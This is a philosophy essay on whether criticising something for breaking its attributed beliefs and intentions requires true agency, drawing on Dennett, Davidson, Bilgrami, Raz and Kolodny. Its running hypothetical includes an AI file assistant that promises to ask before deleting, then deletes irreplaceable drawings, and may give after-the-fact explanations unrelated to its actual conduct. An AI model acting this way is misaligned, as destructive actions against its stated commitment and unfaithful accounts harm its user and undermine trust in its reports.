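# Holding an Agent to Its Attributed Beliefs and Intentions: Whether Criticism Requires True Agency, and What Follows for AI Systems

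## What does it mean to hold something to its beliefs and intentions?

People explain one another's conduct by citing beliefs and intentions. A man takes an umbrella because he believes it will rain, and a woman saves money because she intends to buy a house. These explanations come with expectations. If the woman spends her savings on a holiday while still insisting that she intends to buy the house, her friends may say that her plans are inconsistent or ask what she is thinking. If she had promised her partner that she would save, he may blame her. To hold someone to a belief or an intention is to treat it as something the person can live up to or fall short of.

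Most philosophical work on this practice concerns adult humans. But people also say that companies and computer systems believe and intend things, and complain when a company or system doesn't act accordingly. Does the complaint make sense only if its target really is an agent, or is it enough that the target is well described as having beliefs and intentions?

### The deleted files

In a hypothetical case, the owner of a small architecture practice finds that the shared drive is nearly full and tells an assistant to make room. The assistant replies, "I will not delete any files without asking you." The next morning two hundred files are gone, including the only drawings of a finished house, and nobody has asked the owner.

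Suppose first that the assistant is a human employee who wrote the reply and understood it. She may have forgotten it, or she may have thought that the drawings were duplicates and that duplicates did not count. The owner will ask her why she did it, and may reach a different verdict if her reason is good or give her a formal warning if it is poor.

Now suppose that the assistant is a company that looks after the practice's records. An account manager sent the reply on the company's behalf. Overnight, a technician who had never seen the reply followed the company's standing procedure for full drives and ran a clean-up. Because one employee made the promise and another did the deleting, neither went back on their word, but the owner will still say that the company did.

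In the last version, the assistant is an AI system, a language model connected to tools that list, move and delete files. The model generated the sentence in response to the owner's instruction and issued the delete commands many steps later. If the owner types "Why did you do that?", the model will generate an explanation and very likely an apology, but the explanation may not match anything that guided the deletion.

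The owner may say of any of the three that it "thought the drawings were duplicates" or "meant to ask first". These remarks are attributions, meaning that the speaker credits something with an intentional state, usually to explain or predict what it does. In this technical sense, an intentional state is a mental state that is about something, such as a belief about the drawings. It need not involve doing anything on purpose.

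### Predicting by way of beliefs and desires

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) gives an influential account of how we attribute beliefs and intentions. It describes three ways a human opponent might predict a chess-playing computer's next move. An opponent who takes the physical stance applies the laws of nature to the machine's physical state, which would work in principle but take enormous labour. An opponent who knows the program can take the design stance, assuming that every part works as it should and following the instructions through. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 could no longer be predicted this way, even by the people who wrote them. That leaves the intentional stance, in which the opponent works out the best move open to the machine, given the rules, the aim of winning and the information it has, and expects it to make that move.

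In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a predictor who first decides to treat a thing as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. These beliefs are roughly all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. She works out what it ought to want on the same grounds, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes. She starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers that assumption as the evidence requires. In chess, the method seldom singles out one move, but it narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones.

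A thermostat is the other easy case. An engineer who understands the mechanism learns nothing from being told that it switches off the boiler because it believes the room is warm enough. The "belief" also isn't really about warmth, since, as Dennett points out, the same mechanism with different attachments could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He still declines to draw a line between the thermostat and the human being. As the device gains more ways of sensing the room and acting on it, its states fit fewer other jobs, until it is natural to say that they are about heat and about this room.

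Dennett does exclude the lectern in his lecture hall from the things that have beliefs and desires, because crediting it with a wish to stay where it is predicts only that it will not move, which everyone already knew. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, a "unity condition", under which attributing beliefs and desires is justified when it brings together behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many different cues, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those cases. A thermostat does badly on this test because one mechanism accounts for all its switching.

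The owner of the architecture practice took the intentional stance too. She reasoned that the assistant wanted to free up space and intended to ask before deleting, so it would ask, but it did not. Dennett observes that when such a prediction fails, people first revise the information and goals they have attributed, and only later doubt the thing's rationality. The owner could do this and conclude that the assistant never intended to ask, just as a forecaster corrects a failed forecast without blaming the weather. But she could also keep the attribution and find fault with the assistant. Holding something to its intentions means responding in this second way, and a method of prediction does not by itself settle when that response is right.

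### Being an agent and being interpretable as one

Interpretivists hold that anything the intentional stance works on is an agent, because to be an agent is to be successfully interpretable as one. Realists about agency hold that something is an agent if and only if it has the right states and capacities, regardless of whether anyone can interpret it as one.

Dennett's 1971 definition requires only that attributing beliefs and desires to a system helps to explain and predict it, and he did not mind whether anyone called these states beliefs or "belief-analogues". Ten years later he went further and argued that any system this strategy predicts reliably, across a wide range of behaviour, is a believer in the full sense. People can choose whether to use the strategy, he said, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact, so belief is not in the eye of the beholder. He imagined Martians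 who use physics alone to predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss something real if they did not see that countless other movements would have counted as the same order and had the same effect on the market. Dennett called his position a mild realism and accepted its awkward consequence that when two interpretations fit a confused or self-deceived person about equally well, there is no fact about exactly what she believes.

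The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, counts this as interpretivism and defends a stronger realism. He defines an intentional agent as something that meets at least three conditions: it has representational states, which encode how things are; it has motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be; and it can act on its environment on the basis of both. His example is a man who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. For List, being interpretable as an agent is good evidence that something meets these conditions, but it is not the same as meeting them.

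He adds that sophisticated AI systems and well-organised groups count as agents on either view. The choice between the views still matters for criticism. Suppose the file software had asked before every deletion for a month and then stopped. A realist will ask whether anything inside it ever encoded asking first as a goal and steered its conduct. If nothing did, the month of correct predictions was misleading evidence, and the owner is criticising the software for failing to act on an intention it never had. An interpretivist judges only by the pattern of behaviour. One lapse in a long record leaves the attribution standing, but each further lapse weakens the claim that the software intends to ask, and with it the ground for complaint.

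### What "true agent" can mean

Someone who objects that the software "is not a true agent" may be denying any of several capacities. The least demanding is having real beliefs and goals, which List's three conditions describe. On his account, non-human animals have this capacity. A mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another needs only this capacity to head for the cheese.

Reflecting on one's reasons is a more demanding capacity. An agent that has it can notice that it intends to ask before deleting but is about to delete without asking. It can then consider whether its reasons still support the intention, and give up either the intention or the deletion. The mouse presumably cannot do any of this.

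An agent can reflect on its reasons without grasping moral reasons. List reserves the term "moral agency" for the capacity to judge what is right or wrong, permissible or impermissible, and to respond appropriately to those judgments. A trading program might review its own plans and drop those its evidence no longer supports, yet not understand that misleading a client is wrong. It would not be a moral agent in List's sense.

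People make bad arguments when they confuse these capacities. Some infer from the success of the intentional stance that a system owes its users an apology, and others infer from a system's lack of moral understanding that it has no goals. Dennett's phrase "true believer" can mislead here, since it means only a system that the intentional stance predicts well. But Dennett himself wrote in 1971 that it is much easier to decide whether a machine is an intentional system than whether it is conscious or morally responsible, and he later set further conditions for being a person. List thinks that an AI system could in principle become a moral agent, but he does not think that having goals is enough to make it one.

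### Assessing, demanding an answer, and blaming

Like "agent", "criticism" is used loosely. In its weakest sense it means assessment, the judgment that something falls short of a standard. The owner assesses the assistant when she says that the deletion did not fit its stated plan, and she can say this of the employee, the company or the software. A chess commentator also makes an assessment when he calls a program's move a blunder, without supposing that the program owes him anything.

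Answerability goes further, since something is answerable if others may legitimately demand its reasons. Something is accountable if it is open to blame, sanctions or a demand for repair. The blame may take the form of resentment or indignation, two of what the philosopher P. F. Strawson called reactive attitudes. The employee could be answerable without being accountable. Suppose she deleted the files because malware was spreading through the drive and the owner's phone was off. The owner is entitled to ask for her reasons, but once he has heard them he has no ground for blaming her.

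An engineer at the firm that sells the file software could agree that the output and the deletion conflict, and record the conflict as a defect, but go no further. He could say that asking the model to justify itself will only produce more text, and that there is nothing in the model to blame or punish. In his view, the owner should complain to the firm or ask who gave the software permission to delete.

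In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Shoemaker (2011) argues that moral practice contains three distinct conceptions of responsibility. The first, attributability, concerns what an act or attitude reveals about someone's character, so it is narrower than assessment, which can apply to a chess program. He illustrates the other two with stories about a married couple. Shoemaker considers George answerable when he gives Martha her least favourite flowers every anniversary and she is quietly disappointed. He considers George accountable in the other story, where George has affairs and Martha swings a golf club at him.

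In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, Smith (2012) argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She says that Martha reacts differently to George's two failings because one is more serious, but that he is answerable for both in the same sense. Her discussion of irrationality bears more directly on the engineer. In one example, a man fears spiders but sincerely says that they are not dangerous. Shoemaker holds that the irrationality is the man's own but that he cannot answer for it, because it reflects no judgment he has made. Smith replies that he is answerable for both the fear and the belief, and that anyone who calls him irrational is already telling him to reconsider them. If she is right, criticizing a person for incoherence always involves demanding an answer.

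But her argument covers only what reflects the target's evaluative judgments, its views about what counts in favour of what. It doesn't cover a man's height, for example, since nobody can sensibly ask him to justify it. Smith also notes that someone who calls Joe a coward for not visiting an injured friend in hospital will take the word back on learning that Joe has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. The owner might likewise take back "careless" on learning that a simple script had deleted her files, but still insist that the deletion contradicted what the assistant had told her. So bare assessment is possible where there are no evaluative judgments to answer for. The engineer can stop at assessment only if his software makes no such judgments, and he has not shown that.

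Suppose that attributing a belief or an intention to something explains and predicts its conduct well, but that it once fails to do what that belief or intention requires. Is it appropriate to criticise it for that failure only if it is a true agent? If so, must it have real beliefs and goals, be able to reflect on its reasons, or grasp moral reasons? Or is it enough that the attribution is successful, or that people have a practice of criticising things of that kind? The answer may be different for assessment than for answerability or accountability.

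## Why would attributing a belief or intention bring norms with it?

When the owner of the architecture practice says that her assistant meant to ask before deleting anything and therefore should have asked, few listeners would find the "therefore" odd. Yet the first claim seems only to describe the assistant, as she might describe the drive as nearly full. Several philosophers have tried to explain why the "should" seems to follow. In their view, if it is true that something has a belief or an intention, saying so already implies something about how it ought to proceed.

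They argue for this in different ways, but their claims fit together into one argument:

1. People attribute beliefs and intentions to something by finding a largely rational pattern in what it does. Dennett holds this, and so did the American philosopher Donald Davidson.
2. The pattern is more than evidence. A state is the belief or intention it is partly because of its place in the pattern. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, supplies this premise.
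3. Something that has such states can still depart from the pattern on occasion. Davidson adds this to make room for irrationality.
4. When it departs from the pattern, it falls short of a standard that applies to it, and has not merely done something unusual. Davidson says that the standard is the agent's own. Zangwill (2009), in *Normativity and the Metaphysics of Mind*, says that being subject to the standard is essential to having the state, and Bilgrami (2010), in *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, says that the state is itself a commitment.
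5. So whoever has the state ought to conform to the pattern.

In their 2011 work on group agents, Christian List and Philip Pettit sort the standards that make up the pattern into three kinds. Attitude-to-fact standards concern how beliefs respond to evidence. The employee would fall short of one if she believed the drawings were duplicates although her search of the drive had found only one copy. Attitude-to-attitude standards concern how attitudes fit one another. She would fall short of one if she intended to ask the owner before deleting anything and to clear the folder by midnight, but believed she could not reach the owner until morning. Attitude-to-action standards concern how actions fit attitudes. She would fall short of one if she deleted the files without asking while still intending to ask.

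None of these standards is moral. An employee who had planned all along to destroy the drawings out of spite and lied about asking first could meet all three.

### Failing by one's own standards

Davidson called beliefs, desires and intentions "propositional attitudes" because each is an attitude to something that could be true or false. In "Mental Events" (1970) he proposed that rationality is constitutive of such attitudes, meaning that being rational is part of what it is to have them. "Incoherence and Irrationality", a later essay in *Problems of Rationality*, gives a short argument for this. Someone who believes it is about to rain and wants to stay dry will tend to act on this, such as by taking an umbrella. If she also believes that whenever it rains it pours, she will expect a downpour. An observer uses these links to identify her belief, and having enough of them is also what makes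 it a belief about rain.

*The Normativity of Intentionality* traces Davidson's position to two principles, that a mind is a network of mostly coherent states and that what each state means depends on its role in inferences within the network. Davidson thought that "the irreducibly normative element in all attributions of attitude" tied these principles together. "Normative" here means concerning how things ought to be, not only how they are.

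Davidson worried that if I call you irrational for departing from my standards, I may only be expressing my disagreement with you. He therefore confined himself to cases in which people think or act against their own standards. He gives an example from his own life. One afternoon in Princeton, he walked into the house next door, thinking it was his own. He was a little startled when his neighbour's wife offered him a drink, and he noticed that the furniture seemed to have been moved and that much of it was unfamiliar. He explained each oddity away until he saw that the whole room was a mirror image of his own. He argues that his belief that he was at home was irrational only in combination with another of his beliefs, that a person who needs such strange explanations should consider a different hypothesis.

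But someone might reject the standard of consistency. Davidson imagines a tenant choosing between a large house at $1,000 a month, a medium one at $800 and a small one at $600. The tenant prefers the large house to the medium and the medium to the small, because each step up costs only a little more. But he prefers the small house to the large, because the difference in price is too great. These preferences are inconsistent according to decision theory, but the tenant replies that this is Davidson's standard and not his. Davidson concludes that he should never have tried to get the tenant to accept the principles of decision theory, because everyone who has preferences already subscribes to them. He admits that "subscribe" is misleading, since nobody chooses these principles and any creature that can choose anything already has them. There is also no fixed list of them, and an observer can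 make sense of many kinds of oddity as long as the background is rational.

It is less clear that this makes the standards the agent's own in a way that supports criticism. Davidson explains an agent's own standards as "his usual and best modes of thought and behavior", but what is usual need not be best. A woman who usually cycles to work and one day takes the bus has departed from her usual mode, but nobody thinks she has failed. If the employee's deletion was a failure, that is because asking first belonged to her best mode. The argument about rain supports only the conclusion that a creature with attitudes must be coherent most of the time. It does not establish what makes a mode of thought best, or why the employee should keep to it.

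### Beliefs and intentions as commitments

Davidson treated beliefs and desires as dispositions (tendencies to behave in certain ways under suitable conditions) and added that principles of rationality govern them. Bilgrami thinks this does not go far enough, because he takes the states themselves to be normative. He points out that the word "desire" is ambiguous. A man's desire to smoke a cigarette may be an urge, or it may be his view that he should smoke one. He may have both, but they are distinct. "Belief" is ambiguous in the same way. In the normative sense, someone who believes that there is a table in front of her is committed to believing that there is something in front of her, and that she will hurt herself if she runs into it, even if she has had neither thought.

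Failure is evidence against a disposition, but a commitment can survive frequent failure. If a lump of some substance stays whole in warm water, we doubt that it was soluble. Commitments are different because they involve norms, and people sometimes fall short of norms. Bilgrami discusses only beliefs and desires, but his distinction extends easily to intentions, and it explains the owner's two possible responses to the missing files. If she withdraws the attribution, she is treating the intention as a disposition for which the evidence has run out, whereas if she keeps the attribution and finds fault, she is treating the intention as a commitment.

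Without some condition on having commitments, one could attribute them to anything, even something that never honoured them. Bilgrami's condition is that someone has a commitment only if, on becoming aware of having failed it, he would accept criticism and try to do better. Bilgrami applies this to self-deception. A man says sincerely that he believes his health is fine, though his friends can see how anxious he is about it. Bilgrami says that the man does have this belief, as a commitment, and also has a contrary belief of which he is unaware, rather than being wrong about what he believes. If he would accept correction once he noticed his anxious behaviour, his anxiety shows only that he has not lived up to his belief. By the same test, an employee who says "You're right, I should have asked" and changes how she works did intend to ask. If she instead read her own promise to ask and saw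 nothing to put right, she did not have that commitment, however often she had asked in the past.

Bilgrami also argues directly against the view that beliefs and desires are just dispositions, using what he calls a pincer. One arm adapts G. E. Moore's "open question" argument about goodness. A person can sensibly ask, "I have all these dispositions to do it, but ought I to do it?", whereas nobody who understands the words asks whether a bachelor is unmarried. Bilgrami concludes that words for intentional states cannot mean sets of dispositions. A naturalist, who wants to describe the mind in terms that the natural sciences could use, may reply that intentional states are still identical to dispositions, just as water is H2O even though the two words differ in meaning. Bilgrami answers with the other arm, which comes from Gottlob Frege. Someone can deny that a particular belief is a particular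 set of dispositions without contradicting himself, so the word "belief" must convey something to him beyond the thing it refers to. If what it conveys is not a natural property, naturalism has failed, and if it is, Moore's question applies to it again.

This argument is less decisive than it looks. "I believe that the drawings are duplicates, but ought I to believe it?" is an open question too, so openness alone cannot separate commitments from dispositions. Bilgrami could reply that a different question is closed, namely whether a believer ought to accept what follows from her belief. But a naturalist will say that this question is also open, so the reply assumes the point in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) reports a similar complaint from Anandi Hattiangadi, who argues that anyone who borrows Moore's argument to show that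 meaning is normative also takes on its controversial assumptions. Being prepared to accept criticism also sounds like one more disposition. Bilgrami allows that commitments may involve a second-order disposition to try to do better after failing, but he denies that they reduce to it.

If Bilgrami is right, anything that has a belief or intention is open to criticism, because being open to criticism is part of having one. But it is then much harder to establish that something has a belief or intention. A long run of successful predictions would show, for Dennett, that the file software intended to ask before deleting, but for Bilgrami it would show at most a disposition. Someone who relies on predictive success to establish that the software "intends" to ask, and then criticises it for failing a commitment, has used "intends" in two different senses. Read this way, the five-step argument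 is invalid, because it starts from intentions in Dennett's sense and ends with intentions in Bilgrami's.

### Being under a requirement without meeting it

Zangwill's version, which he calls Normative Essentialism, requires less of the agent. He holds that a desire for something, by its nature, makes it rational to intend that thing, and that a perceptual experience, by its nature, makes it rational to believe what one seems to see. A person is subject to these requirements because she has the attitude. She need not meet them or even tend to meet them, so Zangwill can accept however much human irrationality psychologists find, whereas Davidson has to hold that people are mostly rational. Zangwill also does not require that she would accept criticism.

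The file case shows how such requirements could help to tell one attitude from another. Suppose the employee wonders how much space she would free if the drawings were duplicates. Merely entertaining that thought gives her no rational support for deleting anything. If she believes they are duplicates and wants to make room, she has some support. Zangwill argues that entertaining a thought differs essentially from believing it in this kind of way. But he does not set out in this work to defend his view against non-normative accounts of the mind. He mostly asks what would follow if it were true, so he states the disputed premise carefully but gives little argument for it.

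The conclusion that whoever has the state ought to conform to the pattern can mean two things:

- If she intends to ask, then she ought to ask.
- She ought to make the following true: if she intends to ask, she asks.

In the first version, the "ought" attaches only to the action. This causes trouble when the intention is bad, because an employee who intended to wipe the drive out of spite would be obliged to wipe it. In the second version, the "ought" covers the whole conditional, so she can comply either by carrying out her intention or by giving it up. The second version fits Davidson's view that irrationality lies only in a combination of attitudes or actions, never in a single one. Zangwill deals with such cases differently. His requirements hold only to some extent, and other considerations can outweigh them. In his example, someone seems to see a dagger but knows that he is hallucinating.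 The experience still counts a little in favour of believing that a dagger is there, although all things considered he should not believe it.

### What "normative" might mean

Davidson says that every attribution has a normative element. This could mean that attributing a state to something implies that it is subject to a requirement. The argument depends on that reading, but people who agree with Davidson may mean something weaker.

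They may mean only that intentional states can be assessed, as a chess program's moves can. That is hard to deny, but clocks and smoke alarms can be assessed too, and neither is under a requirement. On this reading, the owner's complaint would have no more force against the software than a complaint would have against a smoke alarm set off by burnt toast.

Or they may mean that beliefs and intentions explain an action by showing what made it reasonable, as well as what caused it. Rey (2007), in *Resisting normativism in psychology*, understands normativism in roughly this way, as the claim that any adequate theory of intentional states involves considerations of value which are not essential to the natural sciences. But people explain unreasonable actions in the same terms. Davidson describes staying up late to argue politics with a friend, knowing that neither will change the other's mind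 and not enjoying it. His exasperation and his wish to set the friend straight explain why he stayed up, though by his own judgment he should have stopped. He would add that such an explanation works only against a background of mostly rational conduct. Even so, this concerns what the person giving the explanation must assume, and it puts no demand on the person whose conduct she explains.

In *What does intentional normativism require?*, Laurier defends normativism by arguing that a judgment can be normative because it essentially involves a normative concept, even if it has no normative force. For example, someone who calls a chess move legal uses the concept of a rule but doesn't tell anyone to make the move. Laurier may well be right, and if so, most attacks on normativism fail to refute it, because they try to show that attributions have no normative force of their own. But a normativism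 without normative force doesn't help the owner. She wants to say that the assistant ought to have asked, and an attribution could be normative in Laurier's sense without supporting her claim.

### Correct and incorrect beliefs

Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss are the best-known critics of the view that the content of thought is normative. The content of a belief is what the person believes, for example that the drawings are duplicates. One popular argument for the view starts from the fact that this belief is correct if and only if the drawings are duplicates. "Correct" sounds like a word of approval, so it seems to follow that people ought to have correct beliefs and ought not to have incorrect ones. Glüer and Wikforss answer that "correct" can also be used just to sort beliefs into true and false. If the drawings were not duplicates, the employee's belief was false, but she may still have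 done everything she ought to have done, for example if a colleague had mislabelled the folder.

Some normativists reply that calling something correct always does more than classify it. When a pianist plays the notes of the *Moonlight Sonata*, it is one fact that she plays those notes, and another that her performance has the feature that makes a performance of that piece correct. According to the encyclopedia entry, this distinction might leave room for an argument that correctness is normative, but the normativist would still have to provide one.

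Philosophers have also struggled to say what the requirement would be. A rule that people ought to believe something if and only if it is true would oblige them to believe every truth, which nobody can do. A rule that they ought to believe something only if it is true does not, on one reading, even forbid false beliefs. Some normativists have therefore replaced "ought" with "may", but critics object that a permission is too weak to explain why people should follow the evidence. Glüer and Wikforss add that no one could be guided by such a rule. To apply it, the employee would first have to settle whether the drawings were duplicates. By then she would already have a belief, and applying the rule would confirm whichever one she had.

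Zangwill avoids most of this by leaving truth out of his requirements. They are "horizontal", meaning that they hold between attitudes, whereas the relation between a belief and the world is "vertical". But the point about "correct" also applies to horizontal standards. One can sort sets of attitudes into the coherent and the incoherent, just as one can sort beliefs into the true and the false, without saying that anyone ought to be coherent. According to the encyclopedia entry, rules of inference might be like what Frege called laws of truth, which state what follows from what and do not prescribe how anyone should think.

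### Identifying a state and binding its owner

One defence of normativism, which the encyclopedia credits to Jarvis, compares a belief to a map. Something is a map only because its purpose is to represent some place, and in that sense it ought to represent the place correctly. This "ought" applies to the map, not to any person, so it does not matter whether anyone could follow it as a rule.

The comparison with maps better supports the view that attributing a belief or intention doesn't bring obligations with it. A map's accuracy conditions determine when it is wrong, but they place no duty on the map. If a map shows a town on the wrong bank of a river, the map is faulty, and if anyone had a duty to do better, it was the cartographer. Similarly, the pattern by which people identify an intention may determine what would count as carrying it out without placing any obligation on whatever has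 the intention.

A normativist can object that a map corresponds to a belief, not a believer, and that Zangwill places the requirement on the person. But owning a map does not create an obligation either. Someone who hangs an inaccurate old chart on her wall has done nothing wrong unless she steers by it when she could have known better. Believers are more like people who steer, since believing that the drawings are duplicates partly means relying on this when deciding what to delete. It is more plausible that believers are under some requirement because they rely on their beliefs and can notice when those beliefs are mistaken. An observer who has only matched their conduct to a rational pattern has not established both of these facts.

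In *Constitutive vs. Normative Accounts of Speech and Mental Acts*, García-Carpintero discusses Glüer and Wikforss's bolder claim that constitutive accounts of meaning and thought are at odds with normative ones. The two at least appear to conflict. One can usually violate a requirement, but if being coherent is part of what it is to have beliefs, then something wholly incoherent is not a believer, and so has not violated a requirement on believers.

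A normativist might answer by comparing belief to ice hockey, which bans spearing, or jabbing an opponent with one's stick. A player who spears someone is still playing hockey but has committed a foul. The ban being in force is part of what makes the game hockey, even if some players break it. Zangwill can likewise say that having beliefs consists partly in being subject to a requirement of coherence, however badly one meets it. Davidson's argument does not establish this, because it concludes only that believers must mostly conform. Hockey players mostly avoid spearing, but one cannot infer from this that there is a rule against it. The rule exists because the sport's authorities adopted it and referees enforce it. If a requirement of coherence is in force for believers, something must put it in force, whether a social practice, as the philosopher Robert Brandom holds, or a reason that every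 believer has to be coherent.

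## Is there a real reason to be coherent?

The ban on spearing applies to everyone who plays hockey, but a person with no reason to play has no reason to obey it. Norms of coherence may be similar. Even if Zangwill is right that anyone who has beliefs and intentions is required to make them fit together, such a person can still ask why she should.

A norm in the thin sense is a standard that something can meet or miss. A norm has authority if whoever it applies to has a reason to comply. In *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality*, Way counts morality and prudence as normative in this stronger sense, but not etiquette or freemasonry. A freemason who gives the wrong handshake breaks a rule of his lodge, even if he had no reason to follow it.

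David Enoch argues in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) that a standard may be inescapable and still lack authority. Someone might be unable to leave a game of chess and yet have no reason to try to win it. If he is right, the fact that people can resign from a lodge but not from having beliefs and intentions does not by itself give them a reason to be coherent.

In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip distinguish coherence, or structural rationality, from substantive rationality. Someone is structurally irrational if her attitudes clash. In one of their examples, she intends to shop for groceries today and believes she must get on her bike now to do so, but does not intend to get on her bike. Someone is substantively irrational if she responds badly to her reasons, for instance by betting her life savings on a horse, though her attitudes may still be coherent. An observer can detect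 a clash while knowing very little. If Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate, a left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist can agree that he is incoherent, even though they disagree about which belief he should drop.

Without knowing what the files contained, the owner of the architecture practice can likewise see that deleting them without asking conflicts with an intention to ask first. But a judgment that requires so little knowledge may also matter little. Kiesewetter, in *Review of Fitting Things Together*, notes that if rationality is only coherence, it is an open question whether anyone has any reason to be rational.

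### When the intention is a bad one

The means-end norm connects what people intend with what they believe they must do to achieve it. Like the claim that someone who intends to ask ought to ask, it has two readings, which philosophers call narrow and wide in scope. Where E is an end and M is a means, they are:

- Narrow scope: if you intend E and believe that M is necessary for E, then you ought to intend M.
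- Wide scope: you ought to make it the case that, if you intend E and believe that M is necessary for E, you intend M.

Bad intentions are a problem for the narrow reading here too. Suppose the spiteful employee intends to destroy the drawings and believes she must also wipe a backup disk to do so, but does not intend to wipe it. According to the narrow-scope norm, she ought to intend to wipe the disk, so she would have given herself a reason to wipe it just by forming her plan. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping problem. Rippon's *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* traces it to a 1981 article by Michael Bratman.

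Beliefs raise the same problem. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe Ali, who believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. If Ali ought to believe whatever follows from his beliefs, he ought to believe that he can fly. John Broome, who helped develop the wide-scope view, pointed out that this rule would also make every belief justify itself, since every proposition entails itself.

The wide-scope norm avoids this, since the employee can also comply by giving up her plan or, if the evidence allows, her belief that it requires wiping the disk. The norm does not require her to give up the plan in particular, but she ought to, because of the ordinary reasons against destroying someone's work.

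In the early 1980s many philosophers held that all of a person's reasons depend on her desires or ends. As Kiesewetter and Worsnip reconstruct it, one argument for this view was that it is irrational not to take the means to one's ends, so anyone who fails to take them is ignoring a reason that comes from her ends. Stephen Darwall answered in 1983 with the case of a man who intends to kill someone in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires a cleaver. If the man does not intend to use a cleaver, he is irrational, but Darwall held that he is only being incoherent and is not thereby ignoring a reason to use one.

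### Does wide scope solve the problem?

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, thinks it does not. He grants that the wide-scope norm does not imply that the employee *ought* to wipe the disk. But if the norm has authority, she has a reason to avoid the combination of intending to destroy the drawings and not wiping the disk. Wiping the disk is one way to avoid it, and Raz holds that people have a reason to do whatever would conform to a reason they have. So she has a reason to wipe the disk, as well as a reason to abandon her plan.

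Everyday cases support Raz. A reason not to combine drinking with driving gives a man who is driving home tonight a reason not to drink. But Raz has to reject a step that many logicians would allow, from "you have a reason to post the letter" to "you have a reason to post the letter or burn it". If that step were valid, his principle would give you a reason to burn the letter. He accepts this consequence in a footnote and calls the step unintuitive and unjustified. Rippon defends the wide-scope norm by arguing that its implicit "or" need not work like the "or" in everyday statements about reasons. Someone who says "you have reason to take the bus or the train" usually means that you have reason to take either, just as "you can have milk or lemonade" permits you to have either.

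A defender of wide scope could also concede that the employee has a very slight reason to wipe the disk, which other reasons vastly outweigh. Raz finds this unbelievable. He says that aiming to kill an innocent person gives someone no reason at all to buy poison.

Kieran Setiya's example of a smoker raises a further problem for the claim that we ought to be coherent. The smoker cannot give up his intention to smoke or his belief that he must buy cigarettes to do so, so he can be coherent only by intending to buy them. If he ought to be coherent, it seems to follow that he ought to intend to buy cigarettes. Kiesewetter finds this unacceptable and concludes that no norm of coherence has authority.

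### Kolodny's "Why Be Rational?"

Niko Kolodny argued in "Why Be Rational?" (2005) that there may be no reason to be coherent as such. Part of his case is that some requirements of rationality are narrow in scope. Suppose the employee believes that she has conclusive reason to phone the owner, but does not intend to phone. She can reason from her belief to an intention to phone, but it would be wishful thinking to reason from not intending to phone to the conclusion that she has no reason to. So rationality seems to require her to form the intention, not just to resolve the conflict in whichever way she likes. But if she had a reason to comply with this narrow requirement, the bootstrapping problem would return, because believing that she had a reason to phone would create one, however foolish the belief.

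Kolodny also finds nothing else that would supply a reason to be coherent in every case. Coherent people tend to get more done, but a habit can be worth having even if it is sometimes useless or harmful. The spiteful employee, for example, does less damage if she never gets round to the disk. A coherent person can also be wrong about nearly everything. And people do not seem to think about requirements of coherence when they make decisions. An employee deciding whether to phone thinks about the drawings and the owner, and would be oddly self-absorbed if she thought about the state of her attitudes.

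Yet we feel that we have to correct incoherence. Kolodny explains this with what he calls the Transparency Account. An employee who believes that she has conclusive reason to phone feels pressure to do so, and takes the pressure to come from that reason, such as the risk that no other copy of the drawings exists. To her, what rationality requires and what she has reason to do seem the same. If her belief is false, she has no reason to phone, but she feels the same pressure. Someone who tells her that it is irrational not to phone is pointing out that, as things seem to her, she has a reason to phone.

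The Transparency Account works less well for people who see no good reason to pursue their own ends. A woman may intend to smoke while believing that she has no good reason to, and then fail to do what she knows is necessary to get cigarettes. She sees no reason to get them, so on this account she is under no pressure to do so, although her plan is as incoherent as anyone's. Kolodny can say that her intention is wrong but her inaction is not. That is reasonable in the case of smoking, but it means giving up the idea that all incoherent planners make the same kind of mistake. *Kolodny on the normativity of rationality* rejects the Transparency Account altogether and sketches an alternative that gives rationality a genuine normative role. *Are There Reasons to Be Rational?* argues that anyone who treats reasons as primitive, meaning that nothing more basic explains them, should accept that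 some of them are reasons to be rational.

### A fault without a broken rule

According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Raz's objections are special cases of Kolodny's wider worries about coherence. But Raz also has an account of what is wrong with people who do not pursue their ends, and it does not depend on how things seem to them.

Raz begins by separating two things that philosophers had treated as one. The first is the reasons people have to take the means to a worthwhile end. These reasons come from the value of the end, whether or not anyone has adopted it. Annabel cares only about her career and not about feeding her two-year-old, but she still has a reason to buy food for the child. The second is the irrationality of someone who has an end and does nothing about it. Raz imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a car and knows she must make an offer to buy it, but cheerfully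 says she will never make one. He says she has an "executive defect", a limit on her ability to be an effective agent. She has this defect even if the car turns out to be a bad one and she was lucky not to buy it.

Raz argues that this defect gives her no reason to repair her attitudes, because there is no reason to avoid contradiction as such. Finding a contradiction among one's beliefs shows that at least one of them is false, which everyone should have assumed anyway, and it often does not show which one. Dropping all of them might mean losing some true ones. When a logical paradox shows that some very plausible principles conflict, for example, people rightly go on accepting them. This argument is convincing for large, scattered sets of beliefs, but less so for the woman with the car, who has only two or three attitudes to examine and could sort them out in a minute.

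The "myth" in Raz's title is that reasoning from ends to means has standards of its own. Raz thinks a lecturer who believes he ought to care about his teaching, but doesn't, has the same failing as one who cares but never writes the detailed comments he thinks good teaching requires. Both are weak-willed, the first about an end and the second about a means.

He does allow that adopting a goal can change a person's reasons, provided the goal is worth pursuing. If someone has set out to run a marathon every day in August, running one on the 20th matters a great deal. Asking before deleting is also a worthwhile policy, so an employee who adopts it may gain reasons she did not have before. Adopting a policy of spite would give her no new reasons.

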